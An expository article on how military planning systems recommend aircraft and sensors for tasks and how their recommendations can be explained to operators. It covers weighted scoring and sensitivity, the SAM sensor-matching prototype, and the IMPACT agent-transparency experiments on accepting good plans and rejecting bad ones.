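# Explaining asset allocation in military planning systems

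## How a planning system scores assets, and what an operator may ask

Military planning systems are software that helps a staff decide which aircraft, vehicle, sensor, weapon or unit should carry out which task. Anything the staff can assign to a task is an asset, and an allocation is the assignment of assets to one task or to hundreds at once. Many of these systems contain a recommender, which proposes one asset for a task or ranks several, and a human operator then decides.

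The operator then has to judge the recommendation. It can be wrong because its data are old, because the designers left out something that matters on the day, or because the system gives speed priority over saving fuel when the commander would not. Designers therefore add features that show why the system chose an asset, how the other candidates rated and what would change the result. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much of a recommendation's inputs, reasoning and expected result a display shows. Operators need enough information to accept good recommendations and refuse bad ones, which rarely means a full account of the software. How much they need is still partly an open question.

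### The air tasking cycle

US forces plan each day of air missions through the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of flying. Its main product is the air tasking order, a directive that sets out the missions for a 24-hour period, down to callsigns, radio frequencies and the tanker each aircraft refuels from. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the stages as follows.

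| Stage | Hours before execution | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan |
| Production and dissemination of the order | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order, with special instructions and an airspace control order |
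| Execution | 0, then 24 hours of flying | Missions flown |
| Assessment | During execution and after | Mission reports and damage assessments |

The four planning stages last 12, 24, 30 and 6 hours, a total of 72, but they do not run end to end. Work on weapons and aircraft begins 12 hours before the target list closes, and the finished order goes out 12 hours before execution begins.

Weaponeering is the choice of a weapon that will have the desired effect on a target. Planners may choose one weapon to make a building unusable for a while and another to destroy what is inside. They then look for aircraft that can carry the weapon through the expected air defences, and for crews, escorts and tankers. In practice, each flying unit promises a set number of sorties a day with a general-purpose load, and the air operations center matches targets to those sorties. A target that needs an unusual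 load leads to a round of calls between the center and the unit. Doctrine gives weaponeering and allocation a single 30-hour block, which makes sense because planners have to try again if no available aircraft can deliver the best weapon for a target.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software will do the weaponeering reliably, but they are more optimistic about allocation, which they compare to the scheduling that parcel companies do every day. They estimate that a step which now takes 12 to 18 hours might take a few, most of it review. This is a projection from commercial practice, since nobody has yet built the complete system they describe. If they are right, planners who now build the plan by hand will mostly be checking one they did not build. They will have to ask why a particular aircraft was assigned to a target, which they would already know if they had matched the aircraft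 to targets themselves.

### One task, four candidates

An air tasking order covers reconnaissance as well as strikes, and a single reconnaissance task shows how a recommender can choose an asset. Suppose the task is to collect imagery of a bridge under cloud, and four aircraft are free. The figures below are invented.

The system drops Aircraft D because its sensor cannot see through cloud. That ability is a hard constraint, a condition that rules out any candidate that fails it, however well the candidate does otherwise. The system rates the remaining three aircraft from 0 to 1 on each of three criteria: time to arrive, fuel used and detectability. Higher is always better, so a high rating for fuel means that the aircraft burns little, and a high rating for detectability means that it is hard to detect. Each criterion also has a weight, which is its share of the total score. The weights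 here are 0.5 for time, 0.3 for fuel and 0.2 for detectability. The system multiplies each rating by the weight of its criterion and adds up the products to get the aircraft's score.

| Candidate | Time (0.5) | Fuel (0.3) | Detectability (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| D | – | – | – | Excluded: sensor cannot see through cloud |

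The system recommends B. Its margin over A, the difference between their scores, is 0.01, and the margin breaks down by criterion:

- time: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.15
- fuel: 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = +0.12
- detectability: 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = +0.04

B scores 0.15 lower than A for arriving later, but 0.16 higher for burning less fuel and being harder to detect. An operator who sees only the order B, A, C cannot tell that A is only 0.01 behind B while C is 0.08 behind.

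How little it would take to reverse the order is a matter of simple algebra. Let the weight on time be *w*, and let fuel and detectability share the rest in their present ratio of 3 to 2, so that their weights are 0.6(1 − *w*) and 0.4(1 − *w*). B's lead over A is then

−0.3*w* + 0.4 × 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.2 × 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.32 − 0.62*w*.

At *w* = 0.5 this gives the 0.01 already found. The difference reaches zero at about *w* = 0.516, and above that A wins. Raising the weight on time from 50 to 52 percent therefore changes which aircraft a commander should send, and few people could say with confidence which of those two weights they meant.

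Weighted sums of this kind have a long history in military decision aids, although CSET's account of the air tasking cycle does not include a scoring formula. Kibler, Watson and colleagues built one such aid for the US Army and described it in *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (1978). It ran on an IBM 5100 portable computer and compared courses of action, which are proposed plans for meeting a goal, including the assets they use. A division commander's staff scored each plan on 24 factors in five groups (terrain, enemy forces, own forces, weather and risk), weighted the factors, and got a total for each plan.

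Users of that aid were meant to weight each factor by the difference between the best and worst plans on it, not by the factor's general importance. If all the candidates would arrive within a minute of one another, arrival time deserves little weight, however urgent the task. In a first trial, five officers worked through two exercises. They scored the plans without much trouble but struggled to set weights in this way. The ranking of the plans stayed the same each time despite their inconsistencies. Eleven officers in a later trial at Fort Leavenworth had the same difficulty, which practice and instruction largely resolved.

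Kibler and colleagues also saw a weakness in the test on *w* above. It uses the common method of changing one weight while the others keep their ratio, but a small change in several weights together can change the winner much sooner. Their program therefore searched for the smallest combined change that would make another plan tie with the winner, and showed the user the resulting weights. If those weights looked wrong, the recommendation stood. If they looked as reasonable as the original ones, the user had to think harder, gather more information, or accept that there was no basis for preferring the winner to its closest rival. In one sample printout, the winner was safe. It scored 79 against 51 for the runner-up, and the weight on own forces would have had to fall from about 50 percent to about 3 percent, with other weights rising to match, for the two to tie. For the reconnaissance task,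 the same search ends at weights of about 0.515, 0.288 and 0.196, which are very close to the original ones.

Staffs that work on paper face the same problem. Army Chemical Review (2016), a US Army bulletin, gives an example in which a staff ranks two plans on two criteria, with 1 for the better plan and 2 for the worse, so the lower total wins. Unweighted, the plans tie at 3. If the staff doubles the weight of the more important criterion, the first plan wins by 4 to 5. If it instead doubles the weight of the less important one, the second plan wins by the same totals, even though the rankings on each criterion have not changed. Army Chemical Review rightly treats the second weighting as an error, but a reader could not detect it from the totals alone.

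### The operator's questions

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' output understandable to people, have published several lists of questions users ask. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed questions in nine categories and used the list in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) wrote a shorter list for automated planners, programs that search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Neither list comes from military operators, so how well the questions fit their work is a matter of judgement. The five useful questions for the reconnaissance task are why the system chose this asset, why it didn't choose a particular alternative, what it left out, how certain the answer is, and what would change the answer.

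A system can answer "why B?" by showing what makes up B's score: 0.30 from time, 0.24 from fuel and 0.14 from detectability. Liao and colleagues note that listing the features that weigh most in a result is one of the most popular ways of explaining it. Such an explanation would give arrival time as the main reason B came first. It would be faithful in the sense that it reports what went into the score, but it would mislead any operator who had A in mind, because arrival time is the one criterion on which B is worse than A.

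Many operators who question a recommendation probably expected a different asset. Fox and colleagues point out that "why did you do that?" often means "I would have done something else". The answer then has to be a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen asset (the fact) with the one the operator expected (the foil). *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) uses these terms and describes how to produce such an explanation when the recommendation is a whole plan. The software turns the user's question into a constraint and plans again. If the user asks why the plan includes an action, the constraint forbids that action; if the user asks why an action is missing, the constraint requires it. The user then compares the two plans and can add further constraints until satisfied.

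With one task and a weighted sum, subtracting scores on each criterion is enough to compare two assets, as with B and A, and no replanning is needed. B scores 0.15 higher than C on time, but 0.03 lower on fuel and 0.04 lower on detectability. D needs a different explanation because it was excluded rather than outscored. Changing the weights would not make it eligible, but a break in the cloud might.

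A correct subtraction of one score from another can still be a poor explanation if it stays in the system's own units. Fox and colleagues reject showing only two heuristic values (the planner's internal estimates of how promising each option is), since the numbers mean little to the person who asked. "0.68 against 0.67" has the same problem. The operator will want the minutes, fuel and risk of detection behind the ratings. They may also use different criteria from the system. If they care only about speed, the right answer is that A is faster, and that the system put half the weight on other things.

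It is harder to show what the system left out, because a ranked list contains only the assets that were not excluded. If D is missing from the screen, the operator cannot tell whether the system ruled it out or had no record that it was available. Listing D with the reason for its exclusion would settle that, but would not help with facts missing from the system's data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four JASSM-ER cruise missiles. The software finds a squadron with two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots to fly them. However, only pilots with a particular qualification may use the missile, and squadrons keep those records locally. Unless somebody has entered the records into the system, it will propose a mission that the pilots may not be qualified to fly. A breakdown of the score would not reveal the problem, but a list of the constraints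 the system checked would at least let a planner notice that crew qualification is missing. The example with B and D also leaves out whether another task needs B more, a question that arises only when assets are allocated across several tasks.

The answer to "How sure is the system?" depends partly on the margin between B and A, but also on how uncertain the ratings and weights are. The margin of 0.01 treats every rating as exact, although arrival times are forecasts. If a headwind cut B's rating for time from 0.6 to 0.57, B would score 0.665 and A would lead. The weights are uncertain too. Kibler and colleagues remark that a user who enters a weight of 70 might just as well have entered 60 or 80. If a display puts "68%" beside B, the operator may also misread B's score as the chance that B is the right choice.

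The last question comes in two forms. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes what-if explanations, which show how changing the inputs or settings affects the output, from how-to explanations, which give a change that would produce a different output. With a what-if tool, the operator might raise the weight on time to 0.6, see A win by 0.716 to 0.664, and still not know how near the turning point was. A how-to explanation would show that A wins above 0.516. Liao and colleagues add the reverse question of how much could change without altering the result. B wins for any weight on time between about 0.318 and 0.516, if the ratio of the other two weights stays fixed, and C wins below that range. This range is probably the most useful figure for a hurried operator, since it shows at a glance that B would still win after a large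 change in the weight in one direction but only a small change in the other.

### Measuring whether a display works

A display might answer all five questions and still not help operators choose better. To find out, researchers have to observe how operators respond to recommendations that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit, and refusing a wrong one is a correct rejection. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments with human subjects, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call refusing correct advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, which CSET also lists among the risks for military systems.

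Hits and correct rejections need separate counts, because a display can improve one while worsening the other. In an invented case, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. With an old display, operators accept 64 of the correct ones and refuse 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so they respond rightly 78 times. A new display makes the recommendations look more convincing, and operators now accept 76 of the correct ones but refuse only 6 of the wrong ones, for a total of 82. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would show an improvement, even though the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch has dropped from 70 percent to 30. The new display may well be worse overall in a setting where one wrong asset can cause a mission to fail or someone to die.

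Counting acceptances also includes cases that reveal nothing about the display, such as when an operator who had already settled on B accepts B. For this reason, ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use measures that count only cases where the person's first judgement and the advice differ. People score well if they start out wrong and switch to correct advice, or start out right and reject wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same idea, keeping acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice separate. Where nobody recorded a first judgement, it estimates the room for change from a control group that decided without AI. That matters for planning systems, where the recommendation may well appear before the operator has formed a view.

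Many evaluations also ask operators how much they trust the system, but higher reported trust does not show that a display works. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Operators' trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match how reliable the system is in the case at hand. If the system has missed the cloud and put D first, trust should fall. A display that kept it high would be harmful, even though the questionnaire results would look like an improvement.

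The trust people report is also only loosely related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a standard trust questionnaire with their use of AI advice. People who gave higher ratings did follow the advice more (a correlation of 0.425), but the ratings accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation, and the advice people follow may be bad. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust, while those who used the system's explanations tended to report higher trust. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and distrust may have led to the checking. Still, a display that got operators to look at the evidence more often could easily coincide with lower trust ratings, and would then appear to have failed if judged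 by those ratings.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people who start a decision with high trust will accept more wrong advice, and that people who start with low trust will refuse more correct advice. If both hypotheses hold, a display that raises trust in all recommendations will produce more hits but fewer correct rejections, as in the invented case above. To increase both, the display would have to raise trust in some recommendations and lower it in others, and a single rating at the end of a session cannot measure that.

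Trust ratings may help to explain why operators ignore a system that performs well, but they cannot replace the two counts. Those counts come mostly from people unlike military planners. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers. Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Making people think before they saw or accepted the advice tended to help. Explanations that listed features or gave examples showed no effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty in the one study they cite for it.

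A proper test of a display for the reconnaissance task would therefore include trials in which the recommendation is wrong and the operator could find out, such as one where the system uses an old weather report and ranks D first. The choice between A and B would make a poor trial because sending A instead of the recommended B lowers the score by only 0.01, under one setting of the weights. Marking that choice as an error would measure agreement with the weights more than skill in judging the advice.

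## Why an asset qualifies or is ruled out: matching sensors to missions

The system in the reconnaissance example ruled out Aircraft D because its sensor could not see through cloud. To do this, it needed records of what the task required and what the sensor could do, and a rule for comparing them. From about 2008, Alun Preece of Cardiff University and colleagues in Britain and the United States built a prototype around such records, called Sensor Assignment to Missions (SAM), with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. SAM recommends sensors for intelligence tasks and the platforms (aircraft or ground stations) that carry them.

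Preece and colleagues designed SAM for coalitions, where an officer can't easily see what equipment the partners own and may know little about sensors. Users therefore state what they want to find out, and the software works out which assets could provide that information. It relies mostly on logical steps instead of a weighted score, and each step can be given as a reason why an asset qualifies or is ruled out.

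### From a question to an aircraft

In *Reasoning and Resource Allocation for Sensor-Mission Assignment in a Coalition Context*, Preece, Pizzocaro and colleagues describe a peace support operation in which British and American bases watch a border and depend on a single supply route. The reasoning for the route is as follows.

1. The staff ask a question in ordinary language: is there suspicious activity on the road?
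2. They break it into narrower questions, one of which is whether there are suspicious vehicles on the road.
3. They restate that as a task the software can process, which is to detect vehicles.
4. The software looks up how good the data must be. For images it uses the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9 according to what an analyst can make out. Detecting particular types of vehicle takes a rating of 4 in visible light or 6 on radar.
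5. It finds types of equipment that can do the job. An unmanned aircraft with an imaging sensor would do, and so would a pair of acoustic arrays, which recognise vehicles by their sound.
6. It looks for individual assets of those types. There are two aircraft but only one working camera, which fits either of them, so it can assign one aircraft with that camera.

An operator can answer "why this aircraft?" by following the steps backwards. The aircraft carries a camera, the camera's images are good enough to detect vehicles, and detecting vehicles answers part of the original question. The staff asked about suspicious vehicles, though, and a NIIRS rating doesn't indicate whether a vehicle is suspicious. Preece and colleagues accept that in practice someone would have to establish what normal traffic looks like before a sensor could pick out the exceptions.

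### The matching rule

Step 5 relies on an ontology, a set of formal definitions of kinds of things and the relations between them. A program can use these to draw conclusions that nobody entered. *Matching Sensors to Missions using a Knowledge-Based Approach* (Preece, Gomez and colleagues) gives the example of a commander who wants constant surveillance of a wide area, which calls for an endurance aircraft. The ontology lists the Predator as a medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft and the Global Hawk as a high-altitude one. Both classes are kinds of endurance aircraft, so both aircraft qualify. The Pioneer is a tactical aircraft, and the ontology rules out any aircraft being both tactical and endurance, so the program can prove that the Pioneer does not qualify. If storms are then forecast as very likely, only the Global Hawk is left, because it can fly above the weather.

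A platform with its sensors is a valid match for a task if each capability the task requires comes from either the platform or one of the sensors. Each required capability is a hard constraint. If no single platform is enough, the program combines several into a package. It keeps a package only if removing any one platform would make it fail the task, so the program can give a reason for including each aircraft.

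A sensor's capability doesn't have to match the required one exactly. Preece and colleagues illustrate this with a night reconnaissance task that requires a device that can work at night and detect infrared.

| Device | Capabilities on record | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared device | Day and night; infrared | Accepted | Offers everything required, and daytime use as well |
| Optical device | Day and night; optical radiation | Rejected | "Optical" could mean infrared or visible light |
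| Night-vision device | Night; visible light | Rejected | Works at night but detects the wrong radiation |
| Video device | Day; visible light | Rejected | Fails both requirements |

The night-vision and video devices fail because their records contradict the requirement, but the optical device fails because its record is too vague to show that it meets the requirement. It may be able to detect infrared, but an operator told only that the software ruled it out would probably assume it can't.

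### Three reasons for leaving an asset out

An asset can drop out at several points in this process, and the operator's remedy depends on where.

| Reason | Where it arises | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task | Matching equipment types to required capabilities | The Pioneer for constant surveillance | Different equipment or a different task |
| Can do it but is unavailable | Checking individual assets | An aircraft whose only camera is in use elsewhere | Repair, permission or release from another task |
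| Can do it less well | Ranking the remaining candidates | A sensor too far away to detect much | A better position or another ranking rule |

An asset may be incapable because its sensor collects the wrong data, because the platform lacks range or endurance, or because the platform can't carry the sensor. It may be unavailable because it is broken or busy, because its owner won't let the user task it, or because the area is in a no-fly zone.

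The difference matters when the border and the supply route both need watching. Either task could use the aircraft or a pair of acoustic arrays, but there is only one working camera and three arrays. If the aircraft watches the route, the border task has to use acoustic arrays. A border operator who hears that an aircraft "does not qualify" might look for a better aircraft, when it would be more useful to ask for the camera.

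SAM could not always report that an asset, such as a Global Hawk, would be suitable but none was free, because it checked the inventory before matching. This order saves work, since matching time grows quickly with the number of equipment types, but it excludes unavailable types before their suitability is assessed. To give commanders that information, the program would have to match first and filter afterwards. That was probably practical at the prototype's scale, as the prototype needed only a few seconds for an ontology of 180 types.

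"Can do it less well" depends on the ranking rule. The first version of SAM listed the cheapest option first, which Preece and colleagues regarded as a stopgap. They doubted that one rule would suit everyone and expected users to want to set their own preferences. Later versions gave each group of assets a utility from 0 to 1. For detection tasks, this is the chance that at least one sensor in the group notices the event:

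utility = 1 − (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂)…(1 − *u*ₙ),

where each *u* is one sensor's chance of detecting it. Suppose two arrays have chances of 0.5 and 0.4 (invented figures). Together they reach 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A third array with a chance of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.85, so it adds only 0.15. If the software leaves that array out, the reason is that the other two already cover most of what it would detect, and calling it a poor sensor would be wrong.

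The method of assignment can make the reasons for an allocation even less clear. Small cases can be solved exactly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the best overall allocation for large numbers of tasks and sensors. SAM therefore has assets bid for tasks and assigns each task the assets with the best bids. It considers free assets for a new task before reassigning any from other tasks. A task may therefore get a worse sensor because a better one was busy when the task arrived, and a display that explained this result by comparing utilities would give a false reason.

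*Agile Assignment of Sensing Assets to Mission Tasks in a Coalition Context*, by Preece, Norman and colleagues, gives a later example in which a user wants to locate SUVs in an area. Two unmanned aircraft with video cameras and three pairs of ground-based acoustic arrays pass the matching stage. Their utilities range from 0.5 to 0.8, and the system picks an acoustic pair. A user who expected video can't learn the reason from the matching rules, because all five candidates satisfied them. The choice came from the utility function, and explaining it raises the same difficulties as explaining any other score.

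### Asking the system why

The early descriptions used a notation meant for software. *Tasking and Sharing Sensing Assets Using Controlled Natural Language* (Preece, Pizzocaro and colleagues, 2012) rewrote them in Controlled English, a restricted form of English that programs can process and people can read. One entry records that a Predator A carries an electro-optical camera and has a visible rating of 6. Another records that this combination can identify wheeled vehicles. Under the rules, anything able to identify an object can also detect it, so the system can assign the Predator to detect wheeled vehicles. In the example, that assignment has a utility of 0.7.

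*CE-SAM* (Pizzocaro, Parizas and colleagues, 2013) describes a tablet version, also called CE-SAM, that let people make requests in ordinary language. In the paper's walkthrough, a user types that he is looking for an intruder. The system maps "looking for" to "detect" but has no entry for "intruder", so it prompts him to choose between a person, a vehicle and an object. He chooses a person and, when prompted for three characteristics, enters suspicious, hostile and unauthorized. The system then shows the request in Controlled English for him to confirm or edit. The eventual result is a Reaper aircraft with an infrared camera, a NIIRS rating of 6 and a utility of 0.6.

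This lets the user catch a misunderstood request, but it explains little about the aircraft, because the three adjectives played no part in selecting it. Pizzocaro and colleagues suggest that the system could use them to search written reports, and say that in the worst case it would look for sensors able to detect a person. The screen still lists the Reaper's task as detecting any intruder, although the rating and utility shown beside it don't measure how well the aircraft can distinguish intruders from other people.

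Preece, Braines and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Machine Conversations to Support Mission-Oriented Information Provision*, built a companion system that lets users explicitly ask "why". It uses short messages called cards. For example, a patrol reports a black saloon car, and the system links it to a wanted man. Anyone who receives that finding can send a "why" card. The reply begins with "because" and gives the reason, which is that the man is linked to a particular registration number and the car has that number. The explanation is faithful because it gives the two facts from which the system drew its conclusion.

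It explains a sighting, though, not the choice of an asset. When the system then sends an unmanned aircraft after the car, the analyst gets a one-sentence summary. She can ask for an expanded version, which would use the stored descriptions of sensors and platforms to justify choosing the aircraft, but Preece and colleagues leave those messages out of their example for lack of space. There is also no card for "why not". The analyst uses a "why" card to ask about something in an earlier message, and an aircraft that the system excluded may never have appeared in one.

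There is little evidence from users. Officials from the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Army Research Laboratory who saw the 2008 prototype singled out its explanations and "what if" feature as especially desirable. Specialists from the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO who saw a tablet version in 2011 liked that sensor details could stay hidden from non-experts. These reactions are compatible if the details appear only on request, but neither demonstration tested this. Experts who commented informally on the card system liked that it repeated their messages back in Controlled English. For CE-SAM, Pizzocaro and colleagues only planned a study with human subjects.

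None of the SAM demonstrations counted how often users correctly accepted or rejected a recommendation, so they can't show whether SAM's reasons helped anyone to refuse a bad one. Related experiments don't show this either. *Sherlock experimental evaluation of a conversational agent for mobile information tasks* (Braines and Preece, 2019) reports tests of a similar interface, but with groups of people who found and reported information rather than judging a recommended asset. *Human agent reasoning using Controlled Natural Language*, a summary from the later DAIS research programme, mentions a planning experiment in which soldiers representing parts of a US and UK brigade exchanged the reasons behind their plans in Controlled English. The summary says the evidence that this helped to reveal inconsistent assumptions is anecdotal.

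### When the stored description is wrong

SAM's explanations accurately reflect its records, but the records may be wrong. If a record lists a broken camera as working, SAM will give a complete and logical justification for sending an aircraft that can't capture images. That justification would mislead the operator even though it faithfully describes how SAM reached its conclusion.

Missing entries are harder to notice. Preece, Norman and colleagues published part of their matching program, which is written in a language based on Prolog, where "not" means that the program failed to prove something. A platform therefore fails the test if the program finds no entry for a required capability, whether the platform lacks the capability or someone forgot to record it. The Pioneer's exclusion was stronger because it followed from a positive statement about tactical aircraft. A display could easily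 show "recorded as unable" for exclusions like the Pioneer's and "no record that it can" for missing entries, so that operators would know when a phone call might be worthwhile.

Preece, Pizzocaro and colleagues point out that a coalition partner could list a camera at a lower NIIRS rating than its real one to keep its full capability secret. If a task needs a rating of 6 and the partner lists a camera rated 7 as a 5, the system will wrongly report to the commander that the camera cannot do the task.

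How quickly records go out of date depends on what they describe. The later version of SAM ran on a network whose shared registry held each asset's location, commitments and operating status. Preece, Norman and colleagues expected new types of equipment, task and capability to appear only rarely, so the general descriptions would need less upkeep. That may be too optimistic where crews modify equipment in the field or a software update changes what a sensor can detect. Removing a lost asset is also easier than adding a new type, because the program can delete the options that used the lost asset, but someone has to describe the new type before the program can include it in any option.

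CE-SAM shared some of this work among users by letting them add concepts such as "intruder" during a conversation. Pizzocaro and colleagues saw that users might define the same word differently, and suggested offering a new term to everyone only after several people had defined it similarly. They left keeping the ontology consistent to future work. Agreement among users would help with vocabulary, but not with detecting that a camera had broken or that a pilot's qualification had lapsed.

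*Human-Machine Conversations to Support Multi-Agency Missions*, by Preece, Braines and colleagues, acknowledges that database entries may be out of date or inaccurate, and suggests that records of where information came from could help people judge it. An asset recommendation would then need to show the source and date of each entry used in the reasoning. An operator who can't check a sensor's capabilities from a planning desk could still see, for example, that the entry for its camera is eight months old.

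## Adding reasons and forecasts to a recommended plan: the IMPACT experiments

SAM could give reasons for the assets it recommended, but nobody measured whether those reasons helped users refuse a bad recommendation. In laboratory experiments for a US project that began a few years later, researchers varied how much the screen showed about a recommended plan and recorded how often people accepted good plans and refused bad ones.

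IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type. The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT through its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. The project aimed to let one operator direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles while software did the detailed planning.

The operator of such a system "calls plays", as a coach does in American football. A play is a template for a common job, such as reconnaissance of a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. Software then works out a detailed plan, and it can also suggest a play unprompted. Either way, the operator has to judge the software's plan.

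### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what the IMPACT screen should show. They took its outline from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, then projects what will happen next. The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model applies the same three steps to a planning agent, which here means software that proposes plans:

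- Level 1 shows the agent's goals, its current state and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 shows the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 shows the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

For the reconnaissance task over the bridge, level 1 would show the proposed aircraft, B, and its route. Level 2 would add that B burns less fuel than A and is harder to detect, and that cloud rules out D. Level 3 would give B's expected arrival time, and perhaps a warning that a headwind could delay it. The operator could see why the system chose B and roughly how certain the recommendation is. None of the levels would show what could change the recommendation, although Chen and colleagues separately recommend a "what if" mode for comparing solutions.

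They also collected ideas for displaying this information. Larger icons could mark vehicles better suited to a plan, so an operator could quickly see why the agent had passed over a vehicle closer to the target. A block of small squares could represent a vehicle's fuel, with a red line at the level where it must refuel and coloured squares for the fuel each plan would burn. A timeline with a row for each vehicle could show when it was busy. A colour-coded list could show how reliable each input was, which would help if the last weather report was very old.

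Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three. An operator in a hurry might manage with the proposed action and the predicted result. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The IMPACT experiments couldn't test it because each version of the screen added information to the previous one, so no participant saw a forecast without the reasons.

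Chen and colleagues wanted operators to accept correct recommendations (hits) and reject incorrect ones (correct rejections) more often. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency.

### Catching three wrong plans in eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first of the experiments, in which college students played the operator. Each student had two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For every mission, a simulated planning agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the student had to choose one of the two.

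Every student used each of three versions of the screen for eight missions. The first gave only the basic plan, such as a sector search concerning a friendly boat. The second added the agent's reasons, covering factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. These appeared in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart with a wedge for each factor. The third also showed uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

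Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions on each screen, always because the agent lacked information, such as an intelligence report or a change in what the commander wanted. The students had this information from the four messages they received before each mission, two of which were relevant to the task.

Bhaskara reports hit and correct-rejection rates for the second and third versions, along with each version's gains over the previous one. Subtracting the second version's gains from its rates gives the rates for the first version. The last two columns below combine the rates with the split of five correct plans to three wrong ones.

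| What the screen showed | Hits | Correct rejections | Right choices in 8 missions | Share of all Plan As accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 64% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 63% |

A student who always accepted Plan A would have been right in five of the eight missions, and students using the basic screen did barely better. They rejected Plan A in 55 percent of the missions where it was wrong, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin, even though they had the messages that exposed the error.

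Adding reasons improved both rates by similar amounts. Adding uncertainty then raised correct rejections by another 14 points but left hits almost unchanged (the two-point difference was not significant). Students accepted about the same share of plans throughout (last column), but more of the plans they accepted were right. This rules out the possibility that the fuller screens simply made them more suspicious of the agent, since they would then have accepted fewer plans overall, including good ones.

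The gain from 67 to 81 percent is based on only three wrong plans per student on each screen, so it amounts to about four more wrong plans caught for every ten students. That is still a useful improvement for a line of text and some see-through icons.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work with the SAT model, offers an explanation of why reasons can expose an error that the agent itself can't detect. An agent may show that its plan depends on three constraints, and an operator who has read the latest reports may know that one of them no longer matters. Suppose a student receives a message that the commander now cares more about coverage than speed. If the student sees only the recommendation, Plan A, they have to work out alone which plan covers more ground, but if they also see that the agent chose Plan A for its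 speed, they can tell at once that it is using the old priority.

The effect of the uncertainty display is harder to interpret. Bhaskara interprets it as encouraging students to question the agent and reject its advice when it was wrong. But a general encouragement to doubt should also have reduced hits, and it didn't. Perhaps the display directed students to the part of the plan that their messages were relevant to. If a message reported on the fog, a line listing the effect of fog as uncertain would almost have shown them where to look. This would be useful in a real system, but the system would have to identify which of its assumptions are doubtful, and it can't list a pilot's qualification as uncertain if its model doesn't include qualifications.

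Response time did not differ between the screens, and neither did the students' ratings of their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Chen and colleagues had instead expected operators to work harder when they had more to read.

The questionnaire measured trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its choice of decisions. Trust in the analysis was the same on all three screens. Trust in the decisions was higher on the fullest screen than on the basic one, and the middle screen did not differ reliably from either. The agent was wrong equally often on all three screens, so its reliability did not justify the higher trust. Students also accepted fewer of its wrong plans, down from 45 percent to 19 percent. One possible reason for the higher trust, which the 2018 review favours, is that people come to trust an agent that shows when it is unsure,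 because they can rely on it to indicate its limits.

### A second screen, and slower decisions

The third version in Mercado's experiment included both what the agent expected to happen and how sure it was, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two had helped. A second team from the same project, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), tried to separate them in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, using a similar base defence task with a redesigned screen.

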